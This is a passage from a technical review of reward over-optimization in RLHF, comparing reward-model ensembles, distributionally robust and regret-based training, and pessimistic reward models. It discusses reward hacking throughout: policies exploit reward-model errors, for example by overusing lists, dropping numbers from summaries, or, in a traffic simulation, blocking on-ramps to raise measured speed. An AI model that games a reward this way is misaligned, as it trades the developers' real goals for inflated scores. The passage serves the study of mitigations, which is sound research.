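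A decline requires a different kind of error, such as the rare, badly overrated answers in the previous section's best-of-n example. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces over-optimization to the policy's shift towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and argues that standard training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. Its method repeatedly corrects the reward model for the answers the current policy gives, without collecting new data, and reached a higher final reward than standard training.

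Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if each answer's proxy score is the posterior mean of its gold reward given the comparisons, then every policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward. More optimization against such a proxy therefore can't lower the expected gold reward. The result requires a correct prior, as does the earlier proof about Bayesian shrinkage. Ordinary reward models do not produce posterior means, because they are trained to find the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

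### More data and better judges

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on what any method can gain from M comparisons. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a policy has no information about the rest. If rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and any answer could suit any prompt, the gain is at most about σ√(2 ln 2M). Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

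They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99 percent of the variation, compared with 80 percent for one based on √M. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained noise. The experiment is good evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but it does not establish whether √(ln M) or ln M is the right formula for the smallest proxy. It also used the gold reward to find the best n, which developers cannot do in practice.

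A more accurate reward model can be worse to optimize against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, some by reasoning first and others by giving only a verdict. On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings.

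With judges of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained against the verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961. The writer trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501. At the same point, a writer trained against an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was rated 542, although that judge agreed with the gold model on only 60 percent of story pairs, compared with 83 percent for the trained reasoning judge.

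The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model gave only verdicts, which may have favoured judges of the same kind, and a smaller follow-up with another gold model was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide for choosing the radius of an ambiguity set. A radius based on it would have been smaller for the trained reasoning judge than for the off-the-shelf one, even though the trained judge's writer received the lower rating.

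### Repeated training with new comparisons

Developers can also collect comparisons of the optimized model's answers and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons.

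In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences, provided that each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed but did not close, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. When training instead continued from an over-optimized policy, the policy often failed to recover.

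Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the last reward model four times as much data. Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores was no better than using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

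### Three ways to combine an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning k scores R₁, …, R_k into one:

- **Mean:** the average score, μ.
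- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the amount of caution.

Suppose five models score one answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all score another answer 1. The first answer scores 2 under the mean rule, so it ranks higher. It scores −2 under the minimum rule and 0 under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, so the second answer ranks higher under both.

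The minimum rule is a strict form of DRO in which the ambiguity set contains only the ensemble's members. It is strict because it uses the worst member for each answer, rather than one for the whole policy. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one model scores them 4 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 4. The policy's average reward is 2 under either model, so ordinary DRO over the two models gives it a value of 2. Under the minimum rule, each answer is worth 0, so the policy is too.

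Reward models in an ensemble also need a common zero point. Training depends only on score differences, so one model could score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others, and the minimum rule would then almost never use its score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison near zero.

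### What the ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single proxy of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the proxies' rewards or penalizing their variance showed no over-optimization with either kind of label, but taking the mean led to over-optimization with noisy labels.

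In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing the gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimization required a penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using real human comparisons. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, to compare ensembles whose members came from different starting models with ensembles whose members shared one. On a summarization task with the largest reward models, best-of-n with the mean rule beat the original model's summaries in 90 percent of cases when the members came from different starting models and 87.3 percent when they shared one. Single reward models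 averaged 85.3 percent.

The choice of rule mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on summarization. During reinforcement learning, over-optimization still occurred with some ensembles. It was more visible when the judge was a separate language model not trained on the same comparisons.

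The studies differ in many ways, but the source of the labels may explain part of their disagreement. Labels reversed at random do not favour any particular feature, but human comparisons can favour one, such as length, and all the reward models may then learn and exaggerate that preference. Wang and colleagues, who use a single reward model in their regret method, also point out that ensembles and similar approaches usually need additional models, data or training stages.

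### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such exaggerations. In the human comparisons for a chat assistant, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward model measured general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it measured factual accuracy. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither taking the minimum of their rewards nor penalizing the variance could prevent them.

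Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem as a formula. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The expected variance among the members' scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, if their zero points agree. For five members, in units of σ², this gives:

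| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean score | Variance among the members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The two columns always add up to 1, so a variance penalty gets smaller as more of the error remains after averaging. Adding members does not solve this, because with a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would leave half of the error variance.

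Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. If every ensemble member scores lists 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if lists really were worth 2 points more. Only outside evidence, such as new human ratings or a check against the correct answer, can distinguish the two cases.

They then used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 12 times, choosing by the minimum 13 times, and choosing by the single model that had looked best beforehand 9 times. Neither the minimum nor the single model differed from the mean by a statistically reliable amount. Used individually, the five models had an average success rate 2.8 percentage points below that of their mean score, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The ensemble also clearly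 reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's score. The test was small, and only 3 percent of the candidate answers were correct, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for one of the rules.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a form of DRO. Let p be the distribution of an answer's possible rewards, for example with equal weight on each ensemble member's score. The robust value of the answer is

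min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) ).

This is the version of DRO without a fixed radius that Gotoh and colleagues use, with β in place of 1/k, so a smaller β means more caution.

To solve it, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in p by e^(−r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Writing out KL(Q‖Q*) and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) = β·KL(Q‖Q*) − β ln E_p[e^(−r/β)].

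Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero at Q = Q*. The robust value is therefore −β ln E_p[e^(−r/β)], known as the entropic risk measure.

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the robust value is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, this formula keeps the first two terms of a series for the robust value and drops the skewness and higher-order terms. The robust value approaches the mean as β goes to infinity and the minimum as β goes to zero.

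Suppose eight of ten members give an answer a score of 2 and two give it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| Rule | β = 2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Entropic formula | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) | 1.44 | −1.60 |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 2, the worst distribution raises the weight of the two low scores from 20 to 40 percent, and the variance penalty is a good approximation. At β = 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the low scores, and the variance penalty gives −1.60. This is lower than any member's score, so no reweighting of the members could produce it. If all ten members had wrongly scored the answer 2, every rule would give 2 for any β, so the formula does not help with shared errors.

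Hahami and colleagues propose setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty used in training, which would remove the need to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues report reinforcement-learning results with a λ of 0.1. In the ten-member example, a λ of 50 would deduct 32 points from an answer whose scores range only from 0 to 2. The variance estimate from an ensemble of five also has a typical error of about 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues report no training experiment, so there is no direct evidence that their default works.

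### The "Bayesian" version

The paper also derives a formula with the opposite signs, β ln E_p[e^(r/β)], which raises the value of uncertain answers. If the reward is normally distributed, the formula gives μ + σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues say that, under a particular likelihood, this is the Bayesian-optimal way to use an uncertain reward model when robustness is not a concern.

That likelihood comes from control as inference, which treats choosing an answer as statistical inference. It shifts the rewards so that the highest possible reward is zero, then assumes that an answer with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability e^(r/β). Averaging this probability over p gives E_p[e^(r/β)], and the formula follows. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, so a gamble scores better than a certain reward with the same average.

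Under ordinary Bayesian decision theory, the correct score for maximizing expected reward is each answer's posterior mean reward, with no bonus or deduction for uncertainty. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean reward of each answer. Adding a KL penalty on the policy does not change this, because the penalty does not involve the reward.

Suppose p is correct in the ten-member example, so the uncertain answer has an average reward of 1.6, and another answer has a certain reward of 1.7. At β = 0.1, the optimistic formula gives the uncertain answer a value of 1.98 and so ranks it first, which loses 0.1 on average. The pessimistic formula ranks the certain answer first, but it would do so even if that answer's reward were only 0.5, which would lose 1.1 on average. If the goal is a higher average reward, the argument for pessimism therefore has to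 be that p is wrong, for instance because the ensemble's scores are too high for the answers that optimization finds.

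## Experiments that train language models against worst-case rewards

An ensemble replaces the ambiguity set with a few reward models. Other researchers define the set mathematically and train a language model directly against its worst case, and their results conflict. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, standard DRO did worse than no correction, while three other groups found that pessimism about rewards helped. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the errors each set allows.

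### Robust to what?

Some methods called "robust" do little to correct the optimizer's curse. The method in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) guards against a change in the mix of prompts, as when people use a model for tasks that were rare in its training data. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution within a fixed total variation distance of the training data. Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The method gives extra weight to the examples with the worst results in each small batch, both when fitting the reward model and when training the policy.

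The second step uses the reward model's scores unchanged, so an answer that is scored too high stays that way under every mix of prompts. If the policy could be optimized separately for each prompt, it would give the same answers whatever the weights, so the reweighting matters only because one network has to serve all prompts. Mandal and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one collection of comparisons and tested them on two others. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, most clearly on reasoning. These results are evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks, but they don't measure how far the scores overstate quality.

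Other methods treat the recorded preferences as unreliable. Mandal and colleagues mention a version of DPO that allows for randomly reversed labels, and training methods that assume someone has corrupted a fixed share of the data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents two DRO versions of DPO and reports that they work well when people's preferences differ from those in the training data. It leaves to future work the problem of reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in a reward. Handling bad labels better makes reward estimates less noisy, which should reduce the curse somewhat. But even with perfect labels, the reward model would still be unreliable on answers unlike those people compared.

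To address over-optimistic reward estimates directly, the uncertainty set has to contain different reward functions, including some in which the highest-scoring answers are worth less than their scores.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues begin with a single prompt and imagine a list of all its possible answers, with proxy scores r̂₁, r̂₂ and so on. In their Wasserstein set, the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences. Since only the mean reward of each answer matters, a set with radius δ reduces to all lists s with

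|s₁ − r̂₁| + |s₂ − r̂₂| + … ≤ δ.

The radius δ is therefore a total budget for errors. One answer can be wrong by δ, or two answers by δ/2 each.

Let πᵢ be the probability that the policy gives answer i. Lowering that answer's score by one unit lowers the policy's expected reward by πᵢ, so the budget does the most damage on the most probable answer. The worst-case expected reward is

Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ × (largest πᵢ).

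Maximizing this worst-case reward is ordinary DRO, called value DRO here. Wang and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that splits its probability equally among the k highest-scoring answers, for some k. The worst-case reward of such a policy is the sum of the k highest scores, minus δ, divided by k. With proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0 and δ = 2, that gives 1 for k = 1, 1.5 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3. Value DRO therefore gives each of the top two answers half the time, as though the proxy had scored them equally.

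Wang and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead. For each list of scores in the set, they compare the policy with the best answer under that same list. Suppose answer j turns out to be the best. Adding δ to its score raises its own value by δ but also raises the policy's expected reward by δπⱼ, so the regret becomes

r̂ⱼ − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ + δ(1 − πⱼ).

The worst-case regret is the largest of these values over all answers j. It is large when a high-scoring answer has a low probability, so the policy can reduce it by giving such answers more often.

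The optimal policy gives each answer below first place a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its score exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top answer gets the remaining probability. In the example, the amounts by which scores exceed t add up to δ, so t is 1.5, because (3 − 1.5) + (2 − 1.5) = 2. The second answer gets (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25, the third gets zero, and the top answer gets 0.75.

| | Empirical optimization | Value DRO | Regret DRO |
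|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three answers | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Worst-case reward | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| True reward if the proxy is right | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| True reward if the top answer is worthless | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Regret DRO gives up less than value DRO when the proxy is right, but loses more when the top answer is worthless. In the last row, the proxy's error of 3 exceeds the budget of 2, so the true scores lie outside the set. The worst-case value of 1.50 that value DRO computes is therefore too high.

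A decision-maker who knows how often the top answer is worthless does better on average by always giving one answer than by using either mixture. If the top answer is worthless less than a third of the time, it is worth more than 2 on average and the policy should always give it; if it is worthless more often, the policy should always give the second answer. This is the Bayesian rule of choosing the highest posterior mean. Mixing the two answers makes sense only as protection when the decision-maker cannot put a probability on the error.

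The two methods also differ in how their answers change with the budget δ. The top answer scores 1 higher than the second, and when δ is below 1, both methods always give the top answer. Just above 1, value DRO jumps to an even split between the top two, while regret DRO shifts gradually and reaches 60 to 40 at δ = 5. Above δ = 5, value DRO gives all three answers equally often, while regret DRO still favours the better-scoring ones, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at δ = 20.

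Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, even with the wrong numbers, regret DRO earns at least as much true reward as value DRO. This is because regret DRO puts at least as much total probability on the best answer, on the best two, and so on. But if the ranking is correct, always giving the top answer does at least as well as either method, so the theorem shows only that regret DRO loses no more than value DRO when hedging is unnecessary. It does not cover the case that causes over-optimization, in which the proxy ranks a bad answer first. Another of their results replaces a policy's coverage in the regret bound with the difference between its coverage and that of plausible rivals.

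### Training a small model with regret DRO

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues sample 16 per prompt. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer's score with the group's average and makes the better answers more likely. They change only the scores, by adding a bonus. The "hard" version gives the whole bonus to the sampled answer with the highest value of score minus δ times probability. The "soft" version divides it among all the sampled answers, giving larger shares to those with high scores and low probabilities. The soft version also has a budget that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model, since reward models tend to be less accurate further from it.

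Robust methods normally use pessimism to lower the scores of doubtful answers, so a bonus is unusual. This bonus keeps the policy from concentrating on one high-scoring answer when others score nearly as well. But if a rare answer scores highly only because the reward model overrates it, the bonus raises that answer's probability when it should lower it.

The policy, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, answered prompts from a public set of assistant conversations. The gold model was a separate, existing reward model. Wang and colleagues used it to label 20,000 pairs of answers and fine-tuned a smaller proxy on these labels. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7 percent of 5,000 test pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest gold reward and the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point. Rewards are gains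 over the starting model. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older standard algorithm.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | Gold minus proxy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret DRO, soft, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | −1.10 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | −1.53 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | −1.15 | 27 |
| Regret DRO, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | −1.25 | 29 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | −1.67 | 36 |
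| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | −1.61 | 33 |
| Value DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | −1.76 | 33 |

The best version of regret DRO gained 13 percent more gold reward than GRPO, which applies no correction. Value DRO gained 38 percent less than GRPO.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism. The other columns don't fit that explanation very well. Too much pessimism should keep the policy close to the starting model or leave it with little proxy reward, but value DRO moved as far as the best regret method and earned the same proxy reward, while its answers scored much lower under the gold model. One possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that its penalty depends only on how often the policy gives its most common answer. This may push the policy towards unusual answers, which the reward model scores less reliably.

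The difference between 1.43 and 0.79 also cannot be attributed to the regret criterion alone, because the best regret method had a growing budget and shared its bonus among answers, while value DRO had a fixed budget. The hard version of regret DRO is a closer match to value DRO. It still beat value DRO, by 1.17 to 0.79, but did slightly worse than both PPO and GRPO. Regret DRO's advantage over ordinary training therefore depends on the refinements as well as on the regret criterion.

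Those refinements relied on the judge's gold scores. Wang and colleagues propose setting the initial budget from the difference between proxy and gold scores on a pilot sample, and they tuned other settings by gold reward on held-out prompts. For the soft version with a growing budget, they tried five growth rates and four settings for how evenly to share the bonus. They report results for the highest of the five rates, so the best value may be higher still. Choosing among up to 20 combinations by gold reward reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so the 1.43 is probably somewhat too high. Reporting each method's peak over about 60 checkpoints adds a similar bias to every row of the table. The shaded bands in the plots show the variation between seeds, but the table has no standard errors, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 0.16 lead over GRPO is.

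The gap between gold and proxy rewards is harder to interpret than the peaks. The two reward models have different scales, so a difference of 1.10 does not measure disappointment in any single unit. Dividing the gold gain by the proxy gain avoids part of this problem. The ratio is 0.57 for the best regret method, 0.51 for PPO, 0.45 for GRPO and 0.31 for value DRO, so the order hardly changes. But the peaks also occur at different distances from the starting model, and the gap normally widens with distance, so GRPO's gap may be larger partly because its model moved further. The gap also uses the raw proxy score instead of the worst-case value, so it does not show whether DRO's worst-case value is too optimistic.

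These results all come from one small policy, with a gold reward model standing in for human judges. Because the gold model also labelled the proxy's training pairs, the experiment leaves out biases that human raters would pass on to a reward model. Wang and colleagues report more over-optimization, and more room for regret DRO to help, with a weaker proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6 percent of pairs. With a stronger proxy that agreed on 95.2 percent, the methods performed similarly.

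### A set that widens where comparisons are scarce

In that experiment, Value DRO's penalty does not depend on how much evidence supports each score. The method allows for the same amount of error whether an answer resembles thousands of compared answers or none. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, build an uncertainty set that does depend on this evidence.

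A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Zhang and colleagues treat the embedding e as reliable and the weights φ as uncertain. They add up the products eeᵀ over all answers in the comparisons to get a matrix M, plus a small constant that makes it invertible. The set contains all weights for which (φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) is at most b², where φ̂ is the fitted list of weights. The score of a single answer can then be too high by at most

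b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e).

In the simplest case, each answer belongs to one of several unrelated types. If the comparisons include n answers of a type, the formula gives a deduction of b/√n, as in the lower-confidence-bound rule for logged data. The proof that the true reward lies within this margin, apart from a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network, so the formula is approximate for a real model.

The earlier scores of 3 and 2, without the third answer, illustrate the effect. If b is 2 and the comparisons include one answer of the first type and 100 of the second, the worst-case scores are 1 and 1.8, and the best policy against this set gives the first answer only 7 percent of the time. If the counts are swapped, it gives the first answer every time. Wang and colleagues' sets lead to the same policies in both cases, 50–50 for value DRO and 75–25 for regret DRO.

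Zhang and colleagues use one worst case for the whole policy, unlike the minimum rule for ensembles. If two answers of unrelated types each have a margin of 1, a policy that gives both equally often therefore loses only 0.71 in the worst case. To reduce pessimism further, they subtract the reward of a set of reference answers, such as good human-written ones, under the same weights, so errors that affect the policy and the references equally cancel out. The objective then partly resembles regret, but it compares the policy with fixed references instead of the best policy. They also keep the usual KL penalty.

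The first experiment tested whether the margin follows the real error. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the margin grew during training as the proxy and gold rewards drifted apart. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this drift less closely, particularly for summaries. Ordinary PPO over-optimized in this setup, but the robust method did not.

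They then trained on real human comparisons. GPT-4 and human labellers judged the results. The percentages show how often the robust method won, tied and lost.

| Opponent | Assistant dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with the same reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same margins, deducted answer by answer | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |

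The second row is the fairest test of pessimism because both methods had the reference answers. The lead on summaries shrinks from 57 points to 16, so most of the apparent benefit came from the references, but a clear advantage remains on both tasks. The answer-by-answer deduction, which used no references, also beat ordinary PPO, winning 50 percent of the summary comparisons and losing 30 percent.

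### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, let the recorded comparisons themselves limit the worst case. They take an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimize

(average score of its own best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + β × prediction error on the comparisons.

The first part lowers the scores of the answers best-of-n currently selects. The second part stops the model from lowering a score if that would contradict people's recorded choices. Scores can therefore fall much further where the comparisons contain little information. β, rather than a fixed radius, determines how much prediction error the worst case may introduce.

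Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with 1 billion parameters to summarize posts, using either the ordinary or the pessimistic reward model. A larger language model judged how often the policy's summaries were better than human-written ones. KL divergences are in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9) | 7.2% (193) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12) | 40.8% (114) |

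Without a KL penalty, summary quality collapsed under ordinary training but not under the pessimistic method. The pessimistic policy moved very far from its starting point and still wrote good summaries, so distance alone did not cause the collapse. But developers normally use a KL penalty, and ordinary training with one came within 0.6 points of the pessimistic method. Combining the pessimistic method with a KL penalty worked worse than using either one alone.

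The pessimistic method had a larger advantage in a test where the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labelled the comparisons also scored the results, so its scores were the true reward. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, against 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. It also improved best-of-n sampling for summaries, from 32.0 to 39.2 percent with 64 answers. The improvement was smaller with 128 answers, from 34.2 to 36.8 percent.

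### Mixing the worst case with the best guess

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that optimizing only the worst case often gives mediocre results. They maximize a weighted average of two rewards:

λ × (best single estimate) + (1 − λ) × (lowest of five estimates).

One reward model produces all five estimates through separate output layers, each of which also outputs an uncertainty for its estimate. The best single estimate is the one with the lowest uncertainty. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary training, and at λ = 0 it trains only on the worst-case reward.

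Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. After 200 updates, average accuracy was 0.99 points higher than with ordinary training at λ = 0.4 and 1.40 points higher at λ = 0.6. After 800 updates, the advantages were 2.42 and 2.03 points. This growth is consistent with ordinary training increasingly exploiting errors in the reward. But the benchmarks measure general ability, which can decline for other reasons, and the study did not track a gold reward during training.

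They also trained one model on the highest of the five estimates and another on the lowest. The model trained on the lowest did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the average of the estimates gave results in between, and accuracy tended to decline late in training.

Part of this benefit may come from weaker training signals rather than better judgement about which answers are bad. Yan and colleagues replaced all five estimates with random numbers, and performance fell less when they used the lowest of the five than when they used a single random reward. The numbers contained no information about the answers, so taking the lowest could not have identified bad ones. The lowest of five standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw, so it changes the policy less. Averaging the five draws would reduce the standard deviation further, to 0.45,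 which suggests that this protection does not require using the worst case.

### How much the shape of the set explains

In all three studies, the deduction depends on evidence about particular answers, whether through similarity to the comparisons, fit to people's choices or disagreement between estimates. The same is true of the variance penalty that Hahami and colleagues derived from KL-based DRO, but not of value DRO in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Value DRO's growing-budget counterpart for regret responds to the policy's overall distance from the starting model, but it cannot single out the answers that the reward model has the least information about. The poor result for value DRO is therefore evidence against one way of building the set, but only weak evidence against worst-case rewards in general.

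The same experiment includes a small test of a penalty that does follow uncertainty. Adding a variance penalty to an ensemble of five reward models raised the gold reward slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00. GRPO did better with a single proxy and no penalty, reaching 1.27. The ensemble's members were built on small language models, and their average seems to have been a less reliable estimate of the gold reward than the single proxy.

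## Errors that lie outside the ambiguity set

The ambiguity sets described so far surround an estimate, and in many of them the radius shrinks as data accumulate. Shrinking the radius makes sense if sampling noise is the only source of error, but a systematic error pushes the estimate in the same direction however much data there is. If human raters favour long or flattering answers that are no better than others, a reward model trained on their choices learns to favour them too, and collecting more comparisons makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

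### More data, worse guarantee

Suppose raters overrate long answers by 0.5, single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst estimates an answer's value as its average rating minus 1.96 standard errors. Without the bias, the estimate for a long answer would be too high 2.5 percent of the time. More ratings shrink the deduction but not the bias, so the biased estimate is too high 17 percent of the time after 4 ratings, 52 percent after 16 and 99.9 percent after 100.

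An error outside the ambiguity set can also lead DRO to choose the wrong answer. Suppose a long answer is worth 1.0 and a short one 1.3, but the ratings favor length, so that with many ratings the estimates settle near 1.5 and 1.3. If both answers have the same number of ratings and the same spread, DRO deducts the same amount from each and picks the long answer at any radius. A radius large enough to cover the bias would keep the claimed value from exceeding the true value, but the regret would still be 0.3. To change the choice, the set has to allow larger errors for long answers than for short ones, so someone must already suspect a length bias. The scores won't reveal that bias, just as they can't reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share.

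Bayesian shrinkage fails the same test. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the analyst keeps 80 percent of an estimate based on 4 ratings and 99 percent of one based on 100. The posterior means of long answers are too high by 0.40 and 0.495 on average, even before any selection. The analyst can add a bias term to the noise model. If each answer's bias is given a standard deviation of 0.5, the share kept never rises above 80 percent, but the analyst has to get that 0.5 from a source other than the ratings.

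### What the data do not contain

The usual KL set contains only distributions that give zero probability to every outcome missing from the data, a property called absolute continuity. If an investor's records cover only companies that survived, every distribution in the set therefore gives bankruptcy zero probability, however large the radius.

The swapped KL set allows unseen outcomes a probability of up to 1 − e^(−δ). This works when an outcome is missing by chance, since a common outcome rarely stays missing as the sample grows, but not when the outcome is missing because of how the data was collected. If 5 percent of companies go bankrupt and the records omit all of them, a radius of 1.92/n allows a bankruptcy rate of up to 9 percent with 20 companies, 1.9 percent with 100 and 0.02 percent with 10,000, so the set contains the true rate only when the sample is small.

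Optimization creates another gap, because it moves the policy towards cases that the data hardly cover. Wang and colleagues call the resulting error decision-dependent. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, a reasonable proxy because the two go together in ordinary traffic. The trained cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely and average speed rises, while the cars stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on human driving would not have shown how badly average speed measures commuting time when the on-ramps are blocked.

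*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example. A model gives answers 1 and 2 with a probability of 49 percent each, and answer 3 with a probability of 2 percent. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. If that feature is 1 for answer 3 and 0 for the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

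Score and quality have a correlation of 0.82 on the model's ordinary answers. Training with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.82, mostly by replacing answer 2 with answer 1. At a strength of 0.02, the model gives answer 3 in 86 percent of cases and average quality drops to 0.47.

### When the highest scores are the least reliable

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of its error, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it does harm.

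As in the earlier shrinkage examples, suppose a score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value given the score is then half the score.

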